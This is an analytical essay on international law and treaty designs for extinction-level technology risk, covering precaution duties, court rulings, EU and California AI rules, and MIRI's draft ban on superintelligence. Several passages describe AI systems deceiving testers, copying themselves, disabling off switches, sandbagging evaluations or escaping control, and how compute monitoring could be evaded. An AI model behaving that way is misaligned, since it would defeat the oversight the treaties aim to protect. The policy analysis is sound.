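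Wilson thought most existing treaties were too weak on precaution. The UN climate convention, like Rio's Principle 15, only rules out uncertainty as an excuse for delay. World trade rules on food safety allow a country to take provisional precautions but don't oblige it to. His treaty would require action once there were "reasonable grounds for concern" that a risk was unacceptable. States would then have to regulate the technology, or prohibit it until further research was done, and its proponents would have to rebut the concern before continuing. If even extensive research could not establish a probability, states would still take steps against the worst case, provided that these cost little. They could also restrict the work until the potential harm fell below a global catastrophe. For instance, nobody could synthesise certain deadly viruses until experts had proved that a vaccine would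 prevent deaths on a global scale.

A **body of experts** would decide when the grounds for concern were reasonable. Wilson modelled it on the US Environmental Protection Agency and gave it power to issue permits, demand reports, set laboratory rules and ban technologies. Its members would include scientists, lawyers, officials and representatives of civil society from around the world. States could overrule it by a majority or two-thirds vote.

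When American judges decide whether to admit expert evidence, they consider whether a claim is testable and whether scientists generally accept it. A claim about extinction will often fail both tests. Wilson therefore proposed either national "science courts" that must consider minority scientific opinion or an international court open to ordinary citizens. The proponent of any activity that the experts singled out would have to show that it posed no unacceptable risk.

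Citizens would get regular safety reports, a forum for debate, and a comment period before any major decision that was not urgent. Civil society groups could attend the members' meetings as observers.

**Scientists, laboratories and publications.** Scientists would need safety training, would have to report colleagues who broke the rules, and would answer to professional bodies like those that discipline American lawyers. Laboratories doing dangerous work would register internationally, give notice of certain experiments and open their records to inspectors. States would allow only as many of these laboratories as regulators could supervise, and would be liable for significant damage if they failed to regulate them properly. Authors would have to remove dangerous details from papers but could publish the rest.

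Wilson did not trust scientists to assess their own work, and cited the physicists who had vouched for the safety of their own Large Hadron Collider. He proposed giving the decision to someone else. Governments might find this harder to accept than a ban they had negotiated themselves, because it would let foreign experts close down a leading industry.

The procedure for adding technologies to the treaty also goes further than the precedent he cites, the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. The experts could propose adding a technology, and a majority or two-thirds vote of the members would then bind all members. The Montreal Protocol lets a two-thirds majority tighten limits on chemicals it already controls, but adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

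Wilson and Baum (2013), in *How to Create an International Treaty for Emerging Technologies*, considered where states might negotiate such a treaty. The UN General Assembly has the standing, but only governments and certain UN bodies can put items on its agenda. AI falls outside the World Health Organization's health mandate, and the OECD had only 34 members, most of them rich countries. Wilson and Baum thought the best option might be a new body that would first study the technologies and later draft the treaty. They also warned of "treaty fatigue", since some poor countries cannot afford to administer more agreements and some rich ones do not want to pay for them.

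### What international courts already require

States already owe one another some of these duties, largely because of disputes about rivers. In 2005 Uruguay authorised a huge pulp mill on the river it shares with Argentina, despite Argentina's strong objections. *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (Payne, 2010) reports that the mill had been running since November 2007 when the International Court of Justice ruled in April 2010. The Court held that assessing environmental impact "may now be considered a requirement under general international law" when industrial activity may do significant harm across a border. InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental law, adds that the assessment must come before the project. But the Court left each state to decide what its assessments should contain.

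In a second river dispute, decided in 2015, the same Court found that Costa Rica had broken international law by building a road along its border with Nicaragua without first assessing the impact. But it found no breach of the duty to prevent significant harm, because Nicaragua had not proved any. Under this approach, a state that takes a serious risk without assessing it, and happens to cause no significant harm, breaches only the procedural duty. If the risk is human extinction, the duty to assess is the only one of the two a court could enforce, because no court would exist after the harm occurred.

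Brunnée reports that two judges objected to this reasoning. Judge Donoghue thought that carelessness at the planning stage could breach the duty of prevention even if no damage followed. Judge Dugard wanted the duty to assess to stand on its own, so that a state could not use a lucky result to argue that it had never owed any care. Either view would help when the harm is extinction, because under both, whether a state has breached its duty depends on what it knew beforehand.

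The Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea had already called precaution "an integral part of the general obligation of due diligence" in its 2011 advisory opinion on the duties of states that sponsor deep-sea mining companies. The chamber applied precaution wherever the evidence is insufficient but there are "plausible indications of potential risks". A state that ignores such indications breaches its duty of due diligence. This lowers the bar for requiring an assessment, as is necessary for an untested technology.

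The International Court of Justice did not take up this idea in 2015, but it moved much closer in its climate opinion of 23 July 2025. It treated precaution, risk assessment, and notice and consultation as parts of due diligence. ASIL, the American Society of International Law, notes that this was only the fifth unanimous advisory opinion in the Court's history. Two of its findings could matter for other technologies:

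- States owe the duty to prevent significant environmental harm to the international community as a whole, as Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict* explains. A state could therefore complain without first proving that it was the particular victim.
- The climate treaties do not displace the general duty. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States* (2025) reports that some high-emitting countries had argued that the treaties should take precedence. By the same reasoning, a weak AI treaty might not excuse a state from taking reasonable care.

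A&O Shearman's *The ICJ and the climate crisis* quotes the Court's description of climate change as an "existential problem of planetary proportions". But advisory opinions are not binding, and the judges could rely on decades of agreed climate science. There is no comparable agreed science for AI or for pathogens that nobody has made.

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, anticipated part of this problem in its 2001 draft articles on transboundary harm. They cover activities with "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm", including harm to people as well as to the environment. They call for prior authorisation, assessment, notice to the states likely to be harmed, and consultation with them. If consultation fails, the state hosting the activity can still go ahead, provided it takes the other states' interests into account. The articles are not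 a treaty, but courts draw on them.

### Consent before import under the Cartagena Protocol

The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, adopted in 2000, goes further by requiring consent. It covers living modified organisms, which have new combinations of genetic material created through biotechnology. Before such an organism first crosses a border for release into the environment, the exporter or its government must notify the importing country in writing and describe the organism and its risks. The importing country has 90 days to acknowledge the notice and 270 days to decide. It can approve the import, with or without conditions, prohibit it, ask for more information or extend the deadline. It must base its decision on a risk assessment, which it can require the exporter to carry out and pay for, and it may refuse the import even if the science is uncertain. A failure to reply does not count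 as consent.

That last rule is the most useful one to copy, because it bars a developer from proceeding until someone approves. Many procedures let a developer proceed after submitting its papers and waiting.

The rest of the protocol is poorly suited to extinction-level risk. The consent procedure does not apply to organisms in contained use, such as those in a sealed laboratory, yet a dangerous pathogen would probably first escape from such a laboratory. A country can also accept a risk only for itself, which makes sense for a fish in its own lakes but not for a pathogen that could spread everywhere. Several major exporters of modified crops, including the United States, are not parties to the protocol.

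### Are states already obliged to regulate AI?

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that, even without a new treaty, states have a legal duty to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI.

Their argument begins with precaution, which they consider a general principle of international law. It first applied to the environment, and treaties on chemicals, biotechnology and food safety have since extended it to human health. Many experts fear that AI could do irreversible damage, and disagreement from other experts is no excuse for inaction. They compare AI to climate change in 1991, when Vanuatu's ambassador told negotiators that small islands could not wait for proof because "the proof, we fear, will kill us."

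The right to life requires states to protect people from private companies as well as from officials. The Human Rights Committee, which monitors compliance with the main UN treaty on civil rights, holds that this duty covers "reasonably foreseeable threats", even if nobody dies. The European Court of Human Rights has applied it to dangerous activities such as a waste site and a reservoir, and expects states to regulate the licensing, operation, security and supervision of such activities. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights adds that a state can be responsible for significant harm to people abroad caused by activities on its territory. A government with AI developers on its territory must therefore assess and regulate their work.

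The claim about precaution is doubtful, and Druzin and colleagues record much of the evidence against it in their footnotes. A World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had yet authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle. The Seabed Disputes Chamber saw only "a trend" towards making it customary law. One scholar they cite would limit the principle to the environment. They rely heavily on the writings of Judge Cançado Trindade, but he acknowledged in his *Separate opinion* in the Pulp Mills case that his conception differed from the majority's. The climate opinion, published after their article, helps their case, though it too concerns the environment.

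Human rights law gives them a stronger basis, but their precedents mostly involve dangers that nobody disputed. In the waste site case, methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul two years after experts had warned the authorities that it might. Where the police have failed to protect a particular person, the European Court requires a "real and immediate risk", which would be very hard to show for ASI. Druzin and colleagues also point out that in *Billy v Australia* the Human Rights Committee considered a threat from rising seas that was 10 to 15 years away. But the Committee found no breach of the right to life, partly because those years left time for protective measures.

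Enforcement is another weak point. One argument for using human rights law is that it has tribunals that hear complaints. But the United States has not accepted the procedure that lets individuals complain to the Human Rights Committee, and China has never ratified the underlying treaty, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Individuals therefore cannot use this procedure against either of the two countries that matter most for AI.

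A narrower version of the argument is convincing. A government that has heard serious warnings about AI on its own territory and does not look into them can hardly claim due diligence. Due diligence therefore includes a duty to investigate, supervise and cooperate with other states. Druzin and colleagues would also like developers to prove safety before putting a product on the market, but they concede that this reading of precaution lacks sufficient international support. In Pulp Mills, the Court declined to infer from precaution that the burden of proof is reversed, so states that want such a rule for AI will have to agree to it.

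### A frontier training run

Suppose a company plans to train a model using 5 × 10^26 computing operations and hopes the model can do most AI research by itself. Under a full set of procedural duties, the company would first use smaller models to predict what the new one could do, and would state which results would make it stop. Outside reviewers would have to approve the plan before training began. Other governments would receive notice, without details that would help someone copy the model, and the public could comment. The company would pause at agreed points during training to test for dangerous abilities, such as deceiving its testers or copying itself to other computers. It would need another approval before using the model internally, because a model that can escape control could do so from the company's own network before release.

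Existing laws require some of this. The EU AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk", which it presumes when a model is trained with more than 10^25 operations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

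| Duty | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Evaluate the model; assess and reduce systemic risks | Publish a safety framework and summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments |
| Do so before acting | Notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass the threshold; no approval needed to train | Publish the summaries by the time of release; no approval needed to train |
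| Independent review | The Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts | Disclose how far outside evaluators took part; no duty to use any |
| Notice and consultation | No notice to states outside the EU; no public comment | Published documents only; no public comment |
| Monitor and stop | Report serious incidents; the Commission can restrict or recall a model | Report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; no power to halt training |

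New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles California's law but gives companies only 72 hours to report a safety incident, and it sets up a state office to oversee them.

The AI Act does not mention human extinction, but its code of practice lists loss of control among the systemic risks that companies should assess. The code also calls for independent evaluators, with some exceptions. Signing it is voluntary, though companies that decline must show that they comply with the Act in some other way. The Commission has been able to fine companies only since August 2026. Some developers also voluntarily give outside evaluators access, which they can withdraw.

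The largest gap is that none of these laws makes the company get permission before training. The EU's duties apply mainly to models that a company puts on the market, so one that it kept purely for its own research might escape them. California does better here, because large developers must regularly send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of models. California's legislature had passed a stricter bill in 2024 that would have required developers, before training a model, to build in a way to shut it down fully, but the governor vetoed it. Even that requirement might not have been enough. Druzin and colleagues warn that a superintelligent system might disable its own off switch or copy itself across the internet.

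### Going through the motions

A developer can complete every step of a procedure and still do exactly what it planned. Under American environmental law, for example, federal agencies must study the environmental effects of major projects. But the Supreme Court held in 1989 that this requirement only rules out uninformed decisions, so an agency that has properly studied the damage a project would cause may still go ahead with it.

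International courts have also been lenient about procedural breaches. In the Pulp Mills case, the International Court of Justice held that Uruguay had failed to notify Argentina properly, but it treated that finding as a sufficient remedy and let the mill keep running. Brunnée wondered whether the turn to procedure was an attempt to "sidestep substance", though she hoped it was a practical way to prevent harm.

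Assessments can do some good even when nobody has to follow them. Opponents can learn from them what to oppose, and a company that has written down a danger will find it harder to plead ignorance later. That may be enough for a pulp mill, which people can fight for years after it opens. An extinction-level risk may leave no chance to act afterwards, so the procedure has to end in an enforceable decision, with refusal as the default, as under the Cartagena Protocol.

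A regulator cannot grant or refuse a licence without some standard for how much risk is too much. States that wanted to avoid arguing about outcomes would still have to agree on a standard or let someone else choose it. Procedure cannot avoid that argument, but it can postpone it until there is more evidence, which is a substantial benefit.

### Never getting to the end

Critics of AI regulation tend to have the opposite worry. Druzin and colleagues cite the legal scholar John McGinnis, who thinks that regulation would give up sure benefits to avoid speculative dangers, and that regulators should wait until they know more. This is a reasonable objection to strict limits, but it is a poor reason to reject a duty to investigate, because regulators are unlikely to learn much unless somebody investigates.

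However, these procedures can cause long delays. American environmental studies, which cannot stop a harmful project, took four and a half years on average between 2010 and 2018, according to the White House's Council on Environmental Quality. Such delays could deprive patients of a treatment or leave a careful developer behind a reckless one. Deadlines would help, and so would limiting the full procedure to the few projects that could plausibly kill everyone. A compute threshold is a crude way to select those projects in AI, and it will miss a dangerous model that needs little computing power.

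Deadlines do not help if the developer faces an impossible test. Nobody can prove that a system more intelligent than its makers will never act against them. If the law requires that proof, the procedure amounts to a ban, and its supporters should defend it as one. The law could instead require evidence that a developer can produce, such as reviewers repeatedly trying and failing to make the system evade its controls. Some risk would remain, and somebody would have to decide whether it is acceptable.

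### Who should decide

Wilson gives most of that power to experts, although they would have to consider public comments. Cremer and Kemp (2024) distrust this arrangement in *Democratising Risk*, arguing that a small, unrepresentative group dominates the study of existential risk. Its most influential members follow Bostrom in counting permanent stagnation as a catastrophe, even if people live well for a billion years. Most people probably don't share that view, yet it can shape which risks the experts consider worth taking.

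They also fear what governments might do in the name of survival. Their main example is nuclear weapons. The danger of a sudden attack became a reason to let the US president alone order a launch, and to surround the military with enormous secrecy. The United States became less democratic without obviously becoming safer. Governments could use the risk of extinction to justify still more drastic emergency powers, and a treaty body with authority over whole industries would be tempting to misuse.

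Cremer and Kemp would have citizens' assemblies debate proposals for reducing risk, which a wider public would then have to approve. They argue partly that the people who bear a risk should have a say in it. They also claim that large, diverse groups make better decisions than small groups of experts, citing a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page, but this claim is less secure. The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in 2014 that the theorem does not support the claim that diversity beats ability, and in any case an abstract model is very different from a judgement about virology.

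The argument from fairness does not depend on the theorem. Virologists can estimate how likely a virus is to escape, but they have no special authority on what chance of human extinction would be worth accepting for a better flu vaccine. A treaty could have experts estimate the risk and apply a limit set by a representative assembly. This would be awkward in practice, because members could not see every dangerous detail, someone would have to choose a fair sample of eight billion people, and future generations could not take part.

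An assembly might also be stricter than the experts. Cremer and Kemp note that the public is often more cautious than governments, and that people who deliberate about a danger tend to become more willing to act on it. They also complain that researchers dismiss bans too quickly, as if no technology could be stopped. Citizens who heard the evidence might decide that no amount of testing would justify building certain technologies.

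## A treaty among states that prohibits a dangerous technology

Some people have already concluded that no test could justify building ASI, and they want states to ban it by treaty. The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has studied the dangers of AI for more than twenty years. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the treaty in fifteen articles with a commentary. Scher and colleagues admit that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it, but they want a text to be ready if that changes.

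### Why the ban would have to cover everyone

A licence is only useful if somebody can tell a safe project from a dangerous one, and Scher and colleagues think nobody can do this for ASI. An automated process creates a modern AI model by adjusting billions of numbers until the model performs well, and nobody can tell from those numbers how it will behave in situations unlike its training. Developers still can't reliably stop their models from lying to users or exploiting loopholes in a task, and a system much more intelligent than its makers should be harder to control. A regulator would know no more than the developers do, so its approval would be a guess. Trial and error would not help either, because a mistake with an AI that could overpower humanity might leave nobody alive to learn from it.

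It also makes no difference who builds artificial superintelligence (ASI). Suppose twenty groups could each build it, and each independently has a 5% chance of destroying humanity. The chance that all of them avoid disaster is about 36%. If nineteen stop, it rises to 95%, so in this example even a ban that one group ignores would do a lot of good. But MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that building ASI with anything like current methods would lead to extinction. If each group has a 90% chance of causing disaster, stopping nineteen of them raises the chance of survival only from practically zero to 10%. The claim that *only* a universal ban helps therefore depends on a very pessimistic view of each project.

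A country that stops alone doesn't gain much time. Scher and colleagues guess that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pact between the two countries would hold for perhaps a couple of years before somebody else caught up.

They also want the ban to begin before anyone has trained a dangerous model. Until then, inspectors only have to look for large training runs, but afterwards they would also have to control every computer that could run a copy of the model.

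People who find Yudkowsky and Soares too gloomy may still accept a weaker version of the argument. Scher and colleagues say that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, and point out that other industries have to guard against far smaller dangers. For new nuclear reactors, for instance, the American regulator aims to keep the chance of core damage below one in 10,000 per year, though most of the world would not notice such an accident.

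One objection is that a single ASI would not be enough for disaster, because if many AI systems had similar abilities, the others might help to contain one that went wrong. Scher and colleagues reply that attack sometimes takes far fewer resources than defence, as may be the case with biological weapons, and that a defence which would eventually work may still arrive too late. Neither side has much evidence, because these systems don't exist. But if one builder is enough for disaster, the treaty needs to be stricter than the one on nuclear proliferation. India, Pakistan and North Korea all obtained nuclear weapons despite that treaty, and humanity has survived.

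### Articles I to IV: the ban and who runs it

Article I bars members from developing or deploying ASI and requires them to prevent anyone on their territory from doing so. They also may not permit activities that "materially advance toward ASI", because nobody knows how far research can go before it is too late. The closest precedent is a 1995 protocol on laser weapons designed to blind people, but it only prohibits using and transferring them. Scher and colleagues needed a broader prohibition because a developer might create ASI by accident.

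Article II defines ASI as AI with enough superhuman ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because no inspector could safely test for that ability, the article directs members to assume that anyone who breaks the training limits without permission is trying to build ASI. Like the ban on chemical weapons, this rule depends on a project's purpose, but members would infer the purpose from the project's size.

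Article III puts the United States and China in charge as the only initial members of an Executive Council. The council decides by consensus, so either country can block a decision. A technical body handles the daily work. If delay would be dangerous, its director can change the limits immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

Under Article XIV, the council can also amend the treaty itself without a vote of the other members. This would be quick, but it lets two governments rewrite everyone else's obligations, whereas Wilson's model treaty gave each member a vote.

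Taiwan produces most of the world's AI chips, but its disputed status makes it difficult for it to join a treaty. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement for nuclear power, under which Taiwan accepts international inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

**Article IV** limits training by the number of computing operations:

- Below 10^22 operations, anyone can train a model without permission.
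- Between 10^22 and 10^24, the developer must submit its code and data beforehand, use only techniques from an approved list, and get written consent from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Above 10^24, training is illegal.
- For models that existed before the treaty, further training above 10^23 is illegal.

The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it, so the ban would limit the computing power used in training. It would start at a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the ban's threshold. People could keep using those models, so the treaty would roughly freeze AI at its present ability.

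### Articles V to VII: counting the chips

Inspectors can enforce these limits only if they know where the chips are. **Article V** gives members 120 days to find every cluster more powerful than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 AI chips and place it in a declared facility. Members must then update their register of chips every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any. Private owners would keep their chips, but some would have to move them into a larger data centre and use them remotely. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so this would affect few hobbyists.

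It is possible to work out how much an owner could do with the largest cluster that escapes inspection. An H100 can perform about 1.98 × 10^15 operations a second at low precision. Scher and colleagues assume that a training run would achieve half of that, which they call optimistic. Sixteen chips would then perform

16 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 operations a second.

| Limit | Operations | Time on sixteen H100s |
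|---|---|---|
| Monitoring begins | 10^22 | 7.3 days |
| Ban on further training of older models | 10^23 | 73 days |
| Ban on training new models | 10^24 | 2 years |

A run of 5 × 10^26 operations, like the one imagined in the previous section, would take a small cluster a thousand years. Scher and colleagues conclude that using small clusters to break the main ban is impractical.

The 73-day figure, which the draft does not give, is less reassuring because someone could download a powerful model released before the treaty and pass the limit on further training in that time, using hardware that inspectors have no right to visit routinely. A cheat could also use many small clusters. A hundred would cost about $50 million and could reach 10^24 operations in a week if they worked together perfectly. The draft treats clusters that work together as a single cluster, which its owner must declare,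 but inspectors would first have to discover the connection.

**Article VI** extends monitoring to chip factories. The industry depends on very few companies, which makes monitoring more practical. One Taiwanese firm, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes all the machines that print their finest features. A factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The council could also cap world production, so that no country could stockpile chips, leave the treaty and quickly overtake the others.

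Under Article VII, inspectors would check what the chips in declared facilities are doing. They could use cameras, measure power consumption or rerun part of a declared job to see whether the results match. With current methods, training a model needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished one. Inspectors could therefore allow only slow cables, which would let a company run its existing models for customers but not train new ones. If inspectors could not confirm a facility's compliance, the facility would have to switch off its chips.

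### Articles VIII to XI: research and inspection

A limit on computing power would not stop AI from advancing, because better methods let developers achieve more with the same number of operations. **Article VIII** therefore bans or controls research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. It also covers research on better AI chips and on ways to train a model across scattered sites. Members may not fund, teach or publish prohibited research, although work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, remains legal.

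Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" and say they take no pleasure in it. Such restrictions have precedents. American law has treated much information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, and in 1975 biologists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed not to perform certain genetic experiments. But this article would close down most of a large field, perhaps for decades, while the Asilomar scientists gave up a few experiments for a while.

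Under **Article IX**, officials would interview researchers, monitor where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, a manageable number to follow. The roughly 70,000 people who attend the main AI conferences would be harder to follow. This article comes closest to the surveillance that critics of a ban fear, because it covers people, while the rules on chips mainly cover buildings.

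Article X relies on members' own intelligence services and on whistleblowers, who could speak out despite any confidentiality agreement and would be entitled to asylum. It also provides for surprise inspections of suspicious sites, which a country must open within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year.

The draft has a serious flaw in how it authorises these inspections. The Executive Council must approve each one by consensus, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection of its own territory. By contrast, under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues took as their model, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it. Adopting that rule unchanged would not help while the council has only two members, but the drafters could deny a vote to the country under suspicion.

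Article XI gives an accused member five days to explain itself. If the council finds a violation, it can demand extra monitoring, make the member give up hardware, or call for sanctions.

### Articles XII to XV: force, revision and leaving

Article XII is the most contentious part of the draft. It allows any member to take "Protective Actions" if there is credible evidence that anyone is building ASI or is about to. These actions include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and bombing data centres. A member should normally try sanctions and diplomacy first, must publish its reasons and the conditions for stopping, and may not use the action to take territory or change a government. Other members agree not to retaliate. The council reviews the action, but possibly only after it has been carried out.

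The legal basis is much firmer against members than against outsiders. Members have consented to the article and outsiders have not, though even members could not contract out of the United Nations Charter, which overrides other treaties. The Charter forbids the use of force except with the Security Council's authorisation or in self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers accept self-defence against an attack that is about to happen, but training an AI model is not an attack in any ordinary sense. Scher and colleagues argue that the speed and scale of the threat may justify acting earlier. That would extend the law considerably, and other states could use the same argument to justify bombing a laboratory for worse reasons.

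They also put milder pressure on states that have not joined. Members would normally refuse to sell these states AI chips or the equipment to make them, so joining would be the easiest way to get either.

Under Article XIII, the technical body tests newly trained models to see whether the limits need to change. Article XIV provides for amendments and a review conference every three years.

Article XV makes the treaty unlimited in duration but lets a member leave with twelve months' notice if "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests in danger. This wording is standard in arms control, but the consequences of leaving are not. A departing country must hand over or destroy its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment, and it remains subject to Protective Actions, so leaving does not free it from the ban.

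The fifteen articles do not specify when the ban should end. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues suggest that before lifting it, governments might want years of success in solving alignment problems, agreement among scientists that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a single development project under global supervision. They think this could take decades.

### Other designs

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) had already proposed a ban above 10^24 operations, with regulation starting at 10^21. This treaty is shorter, and stricter in one respect, since it prohibits possessing and using models above the cap as well as developing them. A cap of 10^24 would therefore outlaw many models that people now use every day. Enforcement is much weaker, because members report their own chips and only promise to negotiate an inspection agency later.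 The treaty doesn't ban research, and relies on an annual conference to adjust the cap as methods improve. It would take effect once two countries ratified it, even if neither had an AI industry.

Miotti would let the future agency lift the cap once it had "compelling evidence" that it could build human-level AI and ASI safely. This condition gives the treaty a stated purpose and a way to end, but the agency would be judging its own ability.

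*Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposes that only a multinational consortium, called MAGIC, be allowed to exceed the cap. Its scientists would work in a sealed facility, without competitive pressure, to study how to control advanced AI. MAGIC would also maintain a "kill switch" for halting training runs or withdrawing models elsewhere, and governments would hold regular drills to test how quickly it worked. Companies below the cap but above a lower danger threshold would have to show that their systems were safe.

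A consortium removes the pressure to race but not the technical problem. An ASI that escaped from an international laboratory would be just as deadly as one that escaped from a company. Scher and colleagues also expect a global project eventually, but they would set it up only once researchers understand alignment much better, before lifting the ban.

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty is more permissive. The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, proposed it in TIME in late 2024. Members, including at least the United States and China, would halt potentially unsafe training once public AI safety institutes, such as Britain's, judged that AI had come too close to escaping human control. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) specified in *International Agreements on AI Safety* that developers above a compute threshold would undergo audits of their models, security and management, and that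 member states would pause any model the institutes found unacceptably risky. The treaty would make no exception for an international laboratory.

The TIME article suggests, as an example of a tolerable risk, a 0.002% chance per year that a model escapes control. It takes this figure from nuclear reactors, but a reactor accident doesn't kill everyone. If a hundred models each carried this risk independently, the chance of at least one escape over fifty years would be about 9.5%. Nobody can measure such small risks in an AI model, and Scholefield and colleagues quote Britain's institute as saying that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. Their treaty also leaves the burden of proof slightly unclear. The institutes "should be convinced" that a model is acceptable, yet the duty to pause arises when they determine that it is not. If the evidence is inconclusive, the model would fail the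 first rule, but the second would not require a pause.

Scholefield and colleagues also found that the proposed thresholds for starting regulation ranged from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. One proposal, the Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, would reserve training above 10^23 operations for a joint laboratory and cap that laboratory's training at 2.5 × 10^25.

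| Proposal | Trigger | Scope | End or exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 10^24 operations for new models | Training, chips and research; existing models stay legal | Unlimited; 12 months' notice, and chips must go |
| Compute-cap treaty | 10^24 operations, or human-level AI | Development, possession and use | Agency may lift the cap; 6 months' notice |
| MAGIC | 10^24 operations | Everyone except the consortium | Consortium proceeds once it has evidence of safety |
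| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Safety institutes find the risk unacceptable | Models above a compute threshold | No end date set |

### Red lines without a list

The Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to agree on limits for AI by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". According to the OECD, it began on 22 September 2025 with the support of more than 50 organisations and 200 prominent people. Ten Nobel laureates and senior employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed, but the heads of those companies did not.

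The call did not specify the red lines. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* points to a statement from the year before, which many of the same people had signed. That statement would forbid AI systems to copy themselves without human approval, seek power, carry out cyberattacks on their own, or deliberately do badly on tests to hide their abilities. These red lines are easier for the public to understand than a limit on the number of operations used in training. But a developer may not discover that a model can cross one until after training it, whereas anyone can calculate the size of a planned training run in advance.

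By early October 2026, governments had not reached the agreement that the call demanded. The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which Partnership on AI (2026) dates to July. The UN had announced the dialogue before the campaign began, so the call cannot be credited with it, and a dialogue falls far short of an enforceable limit. Transformer had expected little concrete progress, largely because the US government was suspicious of international AI rules.

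### When a ban should end

A treaty under which states forgo large benefits needs some account of when its limits should end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, starts from the problem that governments might sign for different reasons. One may fear extinction, another engineered pandemics, another mass unemployment. They could agree on the limit today and still disagree in ten years about whether it had achieved its purpose.

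Finke looks for a condition for ending the ban that reflects the real danger, that everyone can check, that leaves governments some control, and that has worked in earlier treaties. No option does well on all four. A fixed date is easy to check but has nothing to do with safety. Requiring a period without AI accidents would give anyone who wanted the ban to continue a reason to cheat, and the good behaviour of older models is weak evidence about more powerful ones. A council of experts could judge the danger itself, but governments may not want to be bound by its opinion.

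Technical tests can be misleading, even though passing one sounds more objective. Finke describes a case in which paid testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers then opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days.

Earlier arms treaties are little help on this point, because none of those that Finke examined specifies what it would have to achieve before it could end. START, the 1991 treaty on American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, was to last 15 years, with possible five-year extensions. Either side could leave with six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. New START, signed in 2010, was to last ten years, with a possible extension of up to five, and cut the notice period to three months.

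START expired in December 2009, 14 months before New START took effect, and during that time the United States and Russia had no treaty right to inspect each other's missiles. The gap was tolerable because building a new missile force takes longer than that. A similar gap in an AI treaty could be more dangerous, because a developer that already had the chips and a plan could start a prohibited training run the day after the treaty expired.

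Exit clauses also do little to restrain a government that stops cooperating. Russia never gave notice of withdrawal from New START. Instead, it announced in 2023 that it was suspending its participation, accusing the United States of violations, and the treaty expired three years later. Because each country judges its own supreme interests, the requirement to cite extraordinary events mainly obliges a country to explain why it is leaving.

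Finke recommends a first term of five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the limit. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption, and members would have to agree to them. If members could not agree, they might extend the agreement by two years or end it. Members could withdraw with four months' notice, so that they could respond if an outsider began to catch up. Four months is roughly the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up.

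Disagreement among members is the weak point. Under Finke's plan, a government that wanted to resume development could refuse both the conditions and the extension, and the limit would apparently lapse. Under MIRI's draft, the limit stays until both the United States and China agree to change it. If the danger is extinction, MIRI's default is safer, but a treaty with that default is harder to sign because neither country could be sure of ever getting out. A compromise would keep Finke's five-year review but leave the limit in place until members agree on a replacement.

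### Support for a ban

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Scher and colleagues report that tens of thousands of people signed, including researchers and public figures. The second condition would keep the ban in place without public support, even if every expert were satisfied. Like the Budva appeal, the statement is not binding, and it does not specify how to measure either condition.

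Polls suggest that many voters sympathise. Miotti and Wasil cite YouGov surveys from 2023 in which 82% preferred slower AI development and 74% thought policy should prevent AI from becoming superhuman. Organisations that campaign for regulation published these results, and one of them, ControlAI, employed both Miotti and Wasil. It is also easy to favour a ban in a survey that doesn't mention its drawbacks.

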